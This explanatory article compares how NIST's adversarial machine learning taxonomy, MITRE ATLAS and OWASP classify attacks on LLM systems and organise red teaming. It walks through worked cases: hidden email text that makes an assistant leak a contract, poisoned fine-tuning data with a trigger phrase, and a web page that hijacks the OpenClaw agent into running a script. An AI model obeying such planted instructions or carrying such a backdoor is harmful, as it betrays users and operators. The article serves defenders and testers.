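# How AI security frameworks classify prompt injection and other model-level risks, and how they organise red teaming by layer

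## The attacks, the layers and the kinds of framework

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces text in response to a prompt. Companies have built LLMs into email programs, search tools, coding environments and customer service desks, which has given attackers new targets. Some attacks on these products would work on any server, but others exploit the trained model itself, and older security handbooks don't cover those. Several organisations have therefore published frameworks that name and organise the attacks. These organisations include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US non-profit MITRE, the software-security community OWASP, and the companies Cisco and Microsoft.

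These frameworks often file the same attack under different headings, partly because their authors disagree and partly because they wrote for different purposes. Several also call for red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, at more than one layer. A layer is a level of the system that testers can examine separately: the model, the application around it, or the infrastructure beneath.

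### The parts of an LLM application

The model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the code that runs it. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), an LLM system also includes prompts, document search, stored memory, tools, monitoring and the human operators.

When a person types a question, the application puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains the developer's standing instructions (for instance, that the model is a financial assistant and should be brief). Many applications then use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): they look up documents that seem relevant and add passages from them to the prompt before the model answers. In an agent, the model also chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a function that sends an email. The application runs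 the function and adds the result to the next prompt, and this loop continues until the task is finished. Guardrails, which are filters or rules outside the trained model, may check the inputs, the outputs or the actions. All of this runs on hosting, which consists of servers, software libraries, passwords and network connections.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's framework, that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. A company that rents a model therefore takes on the model's existing weaknesses, usually without being able to inspect the training data, and may add new ones by connecting the model to private files.

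### One stream of text

The application joins the system prompt, the user's message, retrieved passages and tool results into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) sets this out formally. The input is x = s‖u, where s is the developer's trusted instructions, u is the untrusted content, and ‖ means concatenation. The same function E turns every token into a vector, whether the token came from s or u. The definition also labels each position as trusted or untrusted, but the model receives only the vectors, not the labels.

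Developers of chat systems use role markers to show where the system prompt, the user's text or a tool's output begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these roles should carry different authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should use a retrieved web page as information without following instructions in it. But the markers are more tokens in the same stream, and the model has to learn from training what to do with them. The paper cites studies in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. *LLMON* (2026), which proposes a markup language for prompts, also says that the usual chat templates do not, on their own, reliably enforce any split between instructions and data.

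Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers learned to prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that the data can never run as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against expecting a similar cure for LLMs, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal separation between instructions and data. The frameworks disagree on whether this is a flaw of the model or of the application that combined the two.

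### The attacks

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. It can be direct or indirect. The CV example below is David C's, and the others are based on cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct prompt injection | Types the unintended instructions into the system as its user | A customer gets a chatbot to print its confidential system prompt | Use |
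| Indirect prompt injection | Hides the instructions in material the system reads | A job applicant puts invisible text in a CV that tells the screening model to approve it | Use |
| Jailbreak | Gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse | A user wraps a forbidden request in a role-play | Use |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with the data a model learns from, or with the documents it looks up, to change its behaviour | Someone buys web domains that a public training set links to and replaces the pages | Training (use, for looked-up documents) |
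| Backdoor | Plants behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | A model drops its refusals whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase | Planted in training, set off in use |
| Evasion | Alters an input slightly so that a model misclassifies it | A car's vision system takes a doctored stop sign for a speed limit sign | Use |
| Model extraction | Copies a model, or recovers its parameters or training data, by querying it | Researchers worked out undisclosed internal dimensions of commercial LLMs from their answers | Use |

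The division between training and use matters because the attacker needs different access for each. To interfere with training, an attacker has to reach the data or the model before release, and the damage is then in the weights of every copy. An attack during use may need only an account, or a place to leave text that the system will read.

The terms overlap more than a table can show. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that gets around restrictions on output. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by what goes wrong. In a jailbreak the model breaks its safety policy, while in a prompt injection it treats an attacker's content as instructions, and the purpose of the injection may be a jailbreak. The victims also tend to differ. A user who talks a chatbot into a forbidden answer is working against the company that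 runs it, whereas in an indirect injection the attacker is a third party and the user is often the victim.

"Poisoning" is used even more loosely. NIST's glossary reserves the term for interference with training, but many writers also use it for tampering with a document in a RAG store, which changes no weights. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the word insufficient on its own because the target might be training data, a document collection, a tool's description or an agent's memory, and each needs its own defence. They also don't treat attack names as mutually exclusive. A poisoned document can deliver an indirect injection, which can extract the system prompt and then misuse a tool. Anyone classifying that incident under a single heading has to decide which step mattered most.

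The term "extraction" is similarly unclear. NIST uses "model extraction" only for attacks that recover a model's architecture and parameters, and lists the recovery of training data separately.

### An office assistant and three ways to attack it

A hypothetical company gives its staff an LLM-based assistant that reads incoming email, looks up company documents and can send messages on an employee's behalf. The company rents the model from a supplier and has fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of its own correspondence. A system prompt sets out what the assistant may disclose, a guardrail scans outgoing messages, and everything runs on a server the company maintains.

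Attack A starts with an email from outside. Its visible text is dull, but hidden text tells the assistant to find a recent contract and send it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the message and sends the contract. The attacker never logs in to anything. Microsoft's red team explains its work with a similar case in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), in which a scammer's email makes a summarising assistant show the user a malicious link.

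In attack B, a contractor who prepares the fine-tuning examples adds a few dozen malicious ones. Each pairs an email that mentions a certain project name with a summary saying that finance has already approved the payment. After fine-tuning, the assistant works normally for months, until an invoice arrives that mentions the project name. Testers who do not know the name would probably find nothing. Retraining may not help much either. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

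Attack C exploits a publicly known flaw in the outdated software library that the server uses to open attachments, so it has little to do with language. An attacker sends a malformed file that uses the flaw to reach machines on the internal network, and documents leak from there. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar weakness in a real AI video service, where an old version of the video tool FFmpeg would have let a crafted file probe internal resources. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

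All three attacks could lose the company money or expose its secrets, but their repairs have almost nothing in common. A software update fixes attack C. To repair attack B, the company would have to find the bad examples and go back to a clean copy of the model. Attack A has no complete repair, and David C advises restricting what the assistant can do after it reads a stranger's email.

### Four kinds of document called a framework

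A taxonomy of attacks sorts them into classes and subclasses by stated criteria and defines each one so that people use the terms consistently. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* is a taxonomy that, for example, classifies the jailbreak as one type of "direct prompting attack". It does not rank attacks by which a company should worry about first, and it describes its guidance as voluntary.

A catalogue of attacker techniques, such as MITRE ATLAS, lists the steps attackers take towards a goal and gives each an identifier. Security staff use the identifiers to describe an incident or plan an exercise. Microsoft's testers, for example, tag the steps of their attacks with any matching identifiers from ATLAS and from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue for conventional intrusions.

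OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications is a different kind of framework, a ranked list of risks. It lists the ten problems judged most pressing in order of priority, with prompt injection first. The ranking shows little about how the risks are related. A risk may be missing from the list only because it ranked below the top ten, whereas an omission from a taxonomy is either a mistake or a decision about scope.

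Testing methods, another kind of framework, set out what a tester should do and to which parts of the system. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides red teaming into four areas: evaluating the model, testing the implementation, assessing the infrastructure and analysing behaviour while the system runs. Some publications combine more than one kind of framework. OWASP's AI Exchange, for example, includes both threats and test procedures. Much of the apparent disagreement between frameworks comes from comparing different kinds as if they served the same purpose.

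### Red teaming, penetration tests and benchmarks

Red teaming was used in conventional security before it was applied to AI. NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attempt, under real-world conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes, which tests how the whole organisation would stand up to an adversary. A penetration test is narrower. NIST's *penetration testing* entry collects several definitions, most of which describe assessors trying to defeat the security features of a particular system, often within agreed constraints.

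The term "red teaming" has taken on a broader meaning in AI. The NIST taxonomy's glossary defines it as a structured effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and potential for misuse. A red teamer may therefore try to elicit an offensive answer rather than steal data. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who mean no harm and run into a failure by accident. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) found that people in the field had not agreed on what the practice was or how it related to red teaming in cybersecurity. The term is still so broad that a claim to have "red-teamed" a product means little unless the reader knows what the testers attacked and how.

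A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, which makes it useful for comparing models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, covers tests of this type and leaves red teaming out of scope as a separate activity. A benchmark doesn't include an attacker who adapts to the model, and this can greatly affect the results. For *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, ran a public set of indirect injection tests on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. The strongest attack in the set succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of those succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not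 used for practice.

The model is now old, but fixed tests are still not sufficient for newer ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, though some were hijacked far more often than others.

A single attempt at an attack is weak evidence, whether it succeeds or fails. LLMs usually pick each next token partly at random, so the same attack on the same system can fail on one try and work on the next. If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If an attack works one time in fifty, a tester who tries it once will nearly always miss it, but an attacker who sends it 25 times has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once.

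CAISI also repeated its attacks. Over five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so the attacks must have failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. The average hides this difference, which is a reason to repeat each test and report each task separately. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* asks testers to run every attack several times and, for agents, to replace a single pass or fail with the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve their stated goal.

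## NIST's taxonomy: attacks sorted by system type, stage and attacker's goal

NIST published the current edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025) in March 2025. It covers attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn statistical patterns from data. A search in July 2024 found more than 11,000 papers on the subject published since 2021, and Vassilev and colleagues include only the attacks that are widely studied and still effective.

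Vassilev and colleagues also exclude accidental failures, and they leave attacks on the platform that hosts an AI system to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. Their scheme therefore doesn't cover attack C on the hypothetical office assistant, in which a malformed file exploits an outdated software library. They do advise readers to secure software, networks and storage, but a company that planned its tests only from their list of attacks would have no reason to look for that flaw.

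### The five axes

The taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The taxonomy has two branches, one for predictive AI and one for generative AI. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as a spam filter does, while generative AI produces new content, so LLMs belong in the generative branch. Evasion attacks, such as the doctored stop sign, have identifiers only in the predictive branch, although Vassilev and colleagues point out that some methods for finding jailbreaks come from research on evasion.

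The second axis sorts attacks by stage, mainly into training and deployment. Most attacks need access at only one of these stages. Among attacks on predictive AI, only backdoor attacks need access at both.

Three of the four goals come from conventional security. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from getting timely and reliable use of the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system do its job badly and produce what the attacker wants. In a privacy compromise, the attacker gets restricted information, such as training data, the model's weights or documents that a RAG system looks up. Security specialists would usually call this a loss of confidentiality. NIST uses "privacy" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, so the theft of a contract counts even if it contains nothing personal.

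The fourth goal, misuse enablement, applies only to generative AI. The attacker gets around technical restrictions set by the system's owner, such as safety training or a system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues don't subdivide misuse by the harm that follows, because the same methods tend to defeat many kinds of restriction.

For generative AI they list four capabilities:

| Capability | What the attacker controls | Attacks that use it |
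| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data control | Some of the examples a model learns from | Data poisoning |
| Model control | The model's parameters, through open weights or a public fine-tuning service | Model poisoning; fine-tuning that removes refusals |
| Query access | Prompts to a deployed model | Direct prompting attacks, prompt extraction, model extraction |
| Resource control | Documents or web pages that the model will read | Indirect prompt injection |

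The last axis is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can see, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but they let a tester examine the worst case. The distinction is less firm in practice because someone can optimise an attack on a model with public weights and then use it on a closed model, where it sometimes also works.

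### The generative branch

Vassilev and colleagues discuss the poisoning of generative models under supply chain attacks, since developers rely on data and models that other people made. They cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Developers collect that much text from across the internet, and finding a few malicious pages in it may be very difficult. Attackers may not need many, because poisoning 0.001% of a web-scale dataset caused targeted failures in research that Vassilev and colleagues cite in the 2023 edition. Later stages of training are exposed too, because developers often gather example instructions and human ratings from many contributors.

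Targeted poisoning changes a model's behaviour on a small number of chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning makes it respond to a trigger. Both names describe the attack's effect, whereas "model poisoning" refers to the method, which is tampering with the model itself. For instance, an attacker might publish a ready-made model with a backdoor that anyone who builds on the model may inherit.

The next class, direct prompting attacks, covers attacks that the system's own user makes through prompts. Direct prompt injection is only one part of this class. NIST defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by someone with more authority, such as the application's developer. Getting a forbidden answer from a model with no system prompt is therefore a direct prompting attack and a jailbreak, but arguably not a prompt injection, although many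 writers would call it one.

These attacks use three kinds of technique. Optimisation methods search automatically for text that makes the model start to comply. Manual methods either pit the model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training, or use inputs that the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a request in a less common language. In automated red teaming, one model writes attacks on a second model while a third judges the results.

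NIST also places information extraction under direct prompting. Attackers may seek training data, the system prompt, documents in the model's context or details of the model's design. For certain combinations of models and datasets, researchers recovered more than 60% of the hidden prompts with a small fixed set of queries. NIST discusses model extraction from LLMs here too, but its identifier appears only in the half of the index that covers predictive AI.

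An attacker can use indirect prompt injection to slow a system down with a pointless task or block its use of a search tool by telling it that the tool is forbidden. The attacker can also make the system produce a false summary, or make an email assistant forward private messages. Some injections could spread like a worm, with each infected assistant sending the malicious email to the user's contacts.

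NIST also classifies tampering with the documents in a RAG store as indirect prompt injection, under the name "knowledge base poisoning". This fits NIST's narrow definition of poisoning, but it stretches the idea of injection, because a planted document may contain a false statement and no instruction.

Vassilev and colleagues give agents about half a page. They treat agents as vulnerable to the attacks above, but with worse consequences, because a hijacked agent can run code or send data out. They define no new class of attack for agents and describe research on agent security as being at an early stage. That description was fair in March 2025, but it is out of date now that NIST's own CAISI has reported large hijacking tests.

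### Identifiers and overlapping goals

The 2025 edition has an index in which every entry has an identifier beginning with "NISTAML". For the main attacks on generative AI, the index uses these headings:

| Attack | Identifier | Availability (.01) | Integrity (.02) | Privacy (.03) | Misuse (.04) | Supply chain (.05) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | NISTAML.018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
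| Indirect prompt injection | NISTAML.015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Data poisoning | NISTAML.013 | Yes | Yes | | | |
| Backdoor poisoning | NISTAML.023 | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Targeted poisoning | NISTAML.024 | | Yes | | | |
| Model poisoning | NISTAML.051 | | | | | Yes |

Prompt injection appears under all four goals because the technique does not determine what the attacker gains. The theft of the contract in attack A is a privacy compromise, but an attacker could use the same email, route and weakness for other goals. Hidden text instructing the assistant to misreport the price in the contract would make the attack an integrity violation, and text that sent the assistant into an endless task would make it an availability breakdown.

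Supply chain, the fifth heading, is a route into the system, not a goal. Cisco, where two of the co-authors work, explains that the diagram of generative attacks omits supply chain attacks because they are not a violation specific to a model. The index includes the heading but lists only model poisoning under it and classifies data poisoning by the attacker's goal, whereas the main text discusses both as supply chain attacks.

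The index also calls NISTAML.018 "Prompt Injection", but in the text Vassilev and colleagues use it for direct prompting attacks, so it covers jailbreaks of a bare model and excludes indirect injection. Under misuse, the index lists only prompt injection, while their diagram also shows indirect injection. The index omits NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, which are used in the text for availability attacks through indirect injection. Jailbreaks and agent hijacking have no identifiers of their own. Model poisoning has three across the two branches, depending on the heading.

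The identifiers are still useful, but a number alone in a test report is ambiguous. "NISTAML.015" identifies the technique as indirect prompt injection but doesn't specify the damage. A tester would do better to give both the attacker's goal and the technique, and to describe them in words.

### Changes between editions

NIST published the previous edition in January 2024, although its number, NIST AI 100-2 E2023, carries the earlier year. That edition already had the two branches and the four goals, but it called the fourth goal "abuse" and defined it as turning a generative system away from its intended use to serve the attacker's own objectives. Almost any successful attack on a chatbot would meet that definition. The 2025 edition calls the goal "misuse" and requires the attacker to get around a restriction that the owner has imposed.

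The narrower definition changed how indirect injection attacks are classified. The earlier edition had a subsection on abuse through indirect injection, which listed fraud, malware and manipulation. In 2025 Vassilev and colleagues dropped that subsection and moved most of its examples, including fraudulent recommendations and self-spreading emails, to the integrity category. This is an improvement, because these attacks usually harm a user who trusted the system's output, and no one has bypassed a content restriction.

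NIST's revised taxonomy also renames "direct prompt injection" as "direct prompting attacks", with injection as a subset. It adds model control to the list of attacker capabilities for generative AI and removes source code control. It also adds a list of public benchmarks and a short section on agents, which were previously one item in a list.

The 2025 edition drops the deserialisation vulnerability, which matters for anyone who uses the taxonomy as a checklist. In this attack, which the 2023 edition listed first under supply chain attacks, a model file contains hidden code that runs when someone loads the file. The 2025 edition limits supply chain attacks to those that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, so a file with ordinary malicious code in it belongs to conventional security. The lead author still warned of the risk in a talk that spring, and the slides (Vassilev (2025),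 in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*) name several common file formats that allow it.

NIST says it restructured the generative AI section to reflect recent developments and how businesses use the technology, and added the index to make communication more consistent. Vassilev gives more specific uses for the index, including compliance-checking software and university courses.

In March 2025 NIST said it planned to update the taxonomy every year. On 1 April it posted a corrected PDF of the report by Vassilev and colleagues, changing only the authors' affiliations and the descriptions of figures. On 3 June it reported an error on page x, the first page of the index, and left the correction for a future revision.

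NIST (2026) released the first public draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026, more than a year after the previous one, and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks on agents, the thinnest part of the 2025 edition, and indexes them separately. It keeps the title and general hierarchy of Vassilev and colleagues, but replaces "AI" with "SI", for Super Intelligence, the US government's new term for AI of all kinds. The March 2025 edition remains the final version until NIST completes the draft.

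### The limits of the mitigations

Vassilev and colleagues list defences for each class of attack and acknowledge that many are weak. Designers can often prove that a cryptographic method is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine learning methods. Developers therefore adopt defences because they seem to work. Researchers often propose defences that look powerful but fail against attacks they had not tried.

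Some theoretical results suggest that more effort will not eliminate the problem. One is that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out, so safety training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model vulnerable. Another is that no detector built on a model can block every impermissible output. In practice, guardrails that are themselves LLMs may also fail on the same inputs as the model they protect.

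These results prove that a successful prompt exists, but they don't establish how long an attacker would need to find it. Testing before release can block many routes of attack and make an attack take more effort than it is worth, which is the most that many conventional defences achieve too. The taxonomy's more measured position therefore seems better supported than Vassilev's claim, on a slide, that the results make security "intractable".

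To help developers detect data poisoning, a dataset's publisher can supply cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, that show whether a web page has changed since the publisher listed it. Hashes can't identify a page that was malicious from the start, and in the 2023 edition Vassilev and colleagues doubted that the method would work for some of the largest datasets. For a finished model, Vassilev calls it meaningless to scan the weights, because nobody can tell from the numbers how the model will behave, yet also recommends scanning any downloaded model. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the scan is for malicious code in the file, but such a scan can't rule out a backdoor in the weights.

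Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a model appeared harmless at full precision and became harmful after quantisation. Testers who examine only the original could miss the harmful behaviour in the quantised copy that customers will use.

The taxonomy's main advice for application developers is to assume that the model will produce malicious output if attackers can reach it. A developer can, for example, give separate models different permissions or let a model deal with untrusted sources only through a narrow interface. These measures limit the damage without depending on the model to recognise the attack. NIST (2026) later announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about incompleteness to AI, and presented it as support for continuously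 monitoring and updating AI defences.

### From a threat to a test

The scheme works well for stating a threat, because managers can see from the statement whom to worry about and what they could lose. In its terms, Attack A is an attempt to obtain a confidential document from a deployed generative system by an outsider who knows nothing about the model but controls an email that the assistant will read. In the index this is indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) with the aim of "compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), for which Vassilev and colleagues give a very similar example.

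Testers given only this classification would not know what to test, because it fits three different tests equally well. They could give the hidden text directly to the rented model and see whether it follows the instructions, check whether the guardrail on outgoing messages detects a contract, or examine whether the assistant should be able to write to strangers at all after reading outside mail. Passing one of these tests is also weak evidence about the others, since a model that resists the current wording may follow a later version, while a limit on recipients would hold regardless of the wording.

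Attack B, the contractor's poisoned examples, is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) with an integrity goal. That classification could similarly lead the company to search the model for triggers, review who can edit the fine-tuning data, or check that nobody pays an invoice based only on a summary. These tests concern different parts of the business, and different people would have to run them.

Sorting by goal can mislead a tester, because one heading can cover attacks that need different tests. The privacy heading includes both membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, and the theft of files through a connected mailbox. A tester can study membership inference with access to the model alone, but the theft can only happen in a complete application with tools. A team that tested only the model could therefore report "no privacy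 weaknesses found" without having tested for the theft.

The capability axis is more helpful. To test attacks that rely on resource control, a tester would plant a document; for query access, open a user account; and for training data control, try to slip an example into the dataset. This establishes where the attack should start, but not which component ought to stop it, how many times to try or what counts as a pass. Vassilev and colleagues come closest to a division by layer in their defences against direct prompting, which they arrange by stage, from changes in training through evaluation to filters and monitoring in deployment. But they present these as options for a defender and give no procedure for checking each one.

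The taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" the question of how an organisation should act on the evidence about attacks and defences. It refers readers to other documents on this question, including NIST AI 600-1, NIST's separate risk profile for generative AI.

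## MITRE ATLAS: attacks sorted as steps in an intrusion

NIST's taxonomy describes an attack by its starting conditions and by what the attacker gains. MITRE's ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) catalogues the steps in between. For the contract theft in attack A, an analyst using ATLAS would record at least three steps: the hidden text takes effect, the assistant fetches the contract, and the assistant sends it to a stranger. A defender could stop the attack at any of these steps.

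### The format of ATT&CK

ATLAS follows the format of its older counterpart, ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as getting into the system (Initial Access) or getting data out of it (Exfiltration). A technique is a way of achieving it, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. LLM Prompt Injection is a technique (AML.T0051), and its indirect form is a sub-technique (AML.T0051.001). ATLAS also has mitigations, which are defences that may help against particular techniques, and case studies, which each describe one attack as a sequence of techniques.

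The ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026) contains 16 tactics. Fourteen refer to a matching tactic in ATT&CK, so people who investigate ordinary intrusions will already know most of the vocabulary. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access covers the ways of reaching a model, from using a product built on it to holding its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack, such as by training a substitute model to practise on.

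According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE started the project with Microsoft and other contributors in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. In October 2021, MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 15 case studies. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, citing MITRE's changelog, reports that ATLAS had 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies by November 2025.

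The figures for individual entries below come from release 2026.07, last changed on 31 July 2026. In August, EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) listed 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, since techniques and sub-techniques together totalled 140 nine months earlier. MITRE now aims for monthly releases, so any count soon goes out of date.

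### Prompt injection, poisoning and the supply chain

Three ATLAS entries cover most of the attacks that other frameworks list at or near the top. The tactics in the table follow MITRE's descriptions.

| Entry | Sub-techniques | Tactics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Direct, Indirect, Triggered | Initial Access, Execution |
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | None | Persistence, AI Attack Staging |
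| AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010) | Hardware, AI Software, Data, Model, Container Registry, AI Agent Tool | Initial Access |

MITRE describes prompt injection as a possible way to gain a first foothold, the tactic ATLAS calls Initial Access. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of ATLAS data, lists it under Execution, which MITRE defines as running malicious code. An injected prompt can have the same effect as malicious code on a system that acts on its input, though it is not code in the usual sense.

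MITRE added the Triggered sub-technique in November 2025 for injections activated by a user action or an event in the victim's environment. Direct and Indirect describe how the text arrives, while Triggered describes when it takes effect, so the labels overlap. Attack A fits both Indirect and Triggered because its text arrives in an email and does nothing until the employee asks for a summary.

Training Data Poisoning covers tampering with training or fine-tuning data, including labels and user feedback. It counts as Persistence because the changed behaviour can remain after the attacker loses access to the data. MITRE uses "poisoning" more loosely than NIST does, because it also applies the word to planting a document in a RAG store. That attack has a separate entry, RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070).

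The supply chain entry is also broader than NIST's category. Its Model sub-technique includes ordinary malware in a model file, which NIST dropped from its 2025 edition. Its Data sub-technique includes tampering by an outside labelling service, which is close to what the contractor does in attack B. An analyst could record attack B under both supply chain compromise, for how the contractor got access, and data poisoning, for what the contractor did next. The closest entry for the trigger is Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004). MITRE lists it only for predictive AI, although LLMs can also have backdoors.

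ATLAS also covers attack C, which falls outside NIST's scope. The attack fits under Exploit Public-Facing Application (AML.T0049), a technique borrowed from ATT&CK that covers attacks on flaws in software that outsiders can reach.

A technique can serve several tactics because attackers can use it for different purposes. MITRE lists three tactics for LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). An attacker may use a jailbreak for Defense Evasion, to get past the model's safeguards and obtain forbidden content. It can also be Privilege Escalation, if the attacker makes an agent use off-limits tools, or Command and Control, if the attacker uses the agent as a channel for sending orders. The prompt might be almost identical each time, so analysts who record only the technique could miss that the threats differ. If they record only the tactic, they could classify the same jailbreak differently.

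The jailbreak entry also covers changes to a model's weights that remove its refusals. NIST's term, by contrast, applies only to attacks through prompts.

### A web page that takes over an agent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can do tasks without continuous supervision. In a case study dated 3 February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page containing an indirect prompt injection could make OpenClaw silently run a malicious script. PromptRiskDB lists the case as "OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection" and classifies it as an exercise, so no criminal was involved.

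The case record links the attack to indirect prompt injection. The other labels in the table are reconstructed from MITRE's definitions and may differ from the steps in MITRE's record.

| Step | Matching ATLAS technique | Kind of step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker writes instructions for the agent | LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | Specific to AI |
| The attacker puts them on a web page | Stage Capabilities (AML.T0079) | Conventional |
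| OpenClaw reads the page while working for its user | Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) | Conventional |
| The model follows the instructions | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect (AML.T0051.001) | Specific to AI |
| The agent uses one of its tools | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Specific to AI |
| The malicious script runs | Command and Scripting Interpreter (AML.T0050) | Conventional |
| The attacker sends the agent further orders | AI Agent (AML.T0108) | Conventional aim, through an AI agent |

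Only the fourth step depends directly on how the model responds to untrusted text. A team that tested the model alone could measure how often it followed instructions in that text, but would not learn whether the agent could run a script without the user's approval. If the agent could not, the attack would stop there even when the model followed the instructions. A conventional penetration test might examine the computer thoroughly without trying a web page that gives the agent instructions.

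MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) mapped attacks on the OpenClaw agent to ATLAS techniques and drew them as flows to identify "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. Defending against one of these techniques can block several attacks, including some that start with a previously unseen prompt.

### The techniques added for agents

Much of the vocabulary for agents is new. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a first group of techniques, added in September 2025, came from work with the agent security company Zenity. The dates below are when MITRE created each entry.

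| Created | Technique | What the attacker does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2025 | AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | Plants instructions in an agent's memory or in a continuing conversation |
| September 2025 | Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Changes settings, which can affect every agent that shares them |
| September 2025 | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) | Uses an agent's tools, such as email, to send data out |
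| January 2026 | Poisoned AI Agent Tool (AML.T0011.002) | Relies on the victim to invoke a tool with malicious code or instructions |
| March 2026 | AI Supply Chain Compromise: AI Agent Tool (AML.T0010.005) | Compromises a tool that the victim then connects to an agent |
| March 2026 | Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002) | Makes an agent waste money on pointless calls or endless loops |
| July 2026 | Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) | Alters the template, packaged with a model, that assembles its prompts |

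In May 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) said its Secure AI project had helped update and expand ATLAS with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, covering both LLMs and agents.

Several of the additions show that testers can stop too early or look in the wrong place. An agent that stores a malicious instruction in its memory may behave normally for the rest of the conversation and act on the instruction in a later one, so testers who stop after the first conversation will miss it. An attacker can also change the prompt template to insert covert instructions into later requests without changing the weights, so testers need to check the rest of the package as well as the weights.

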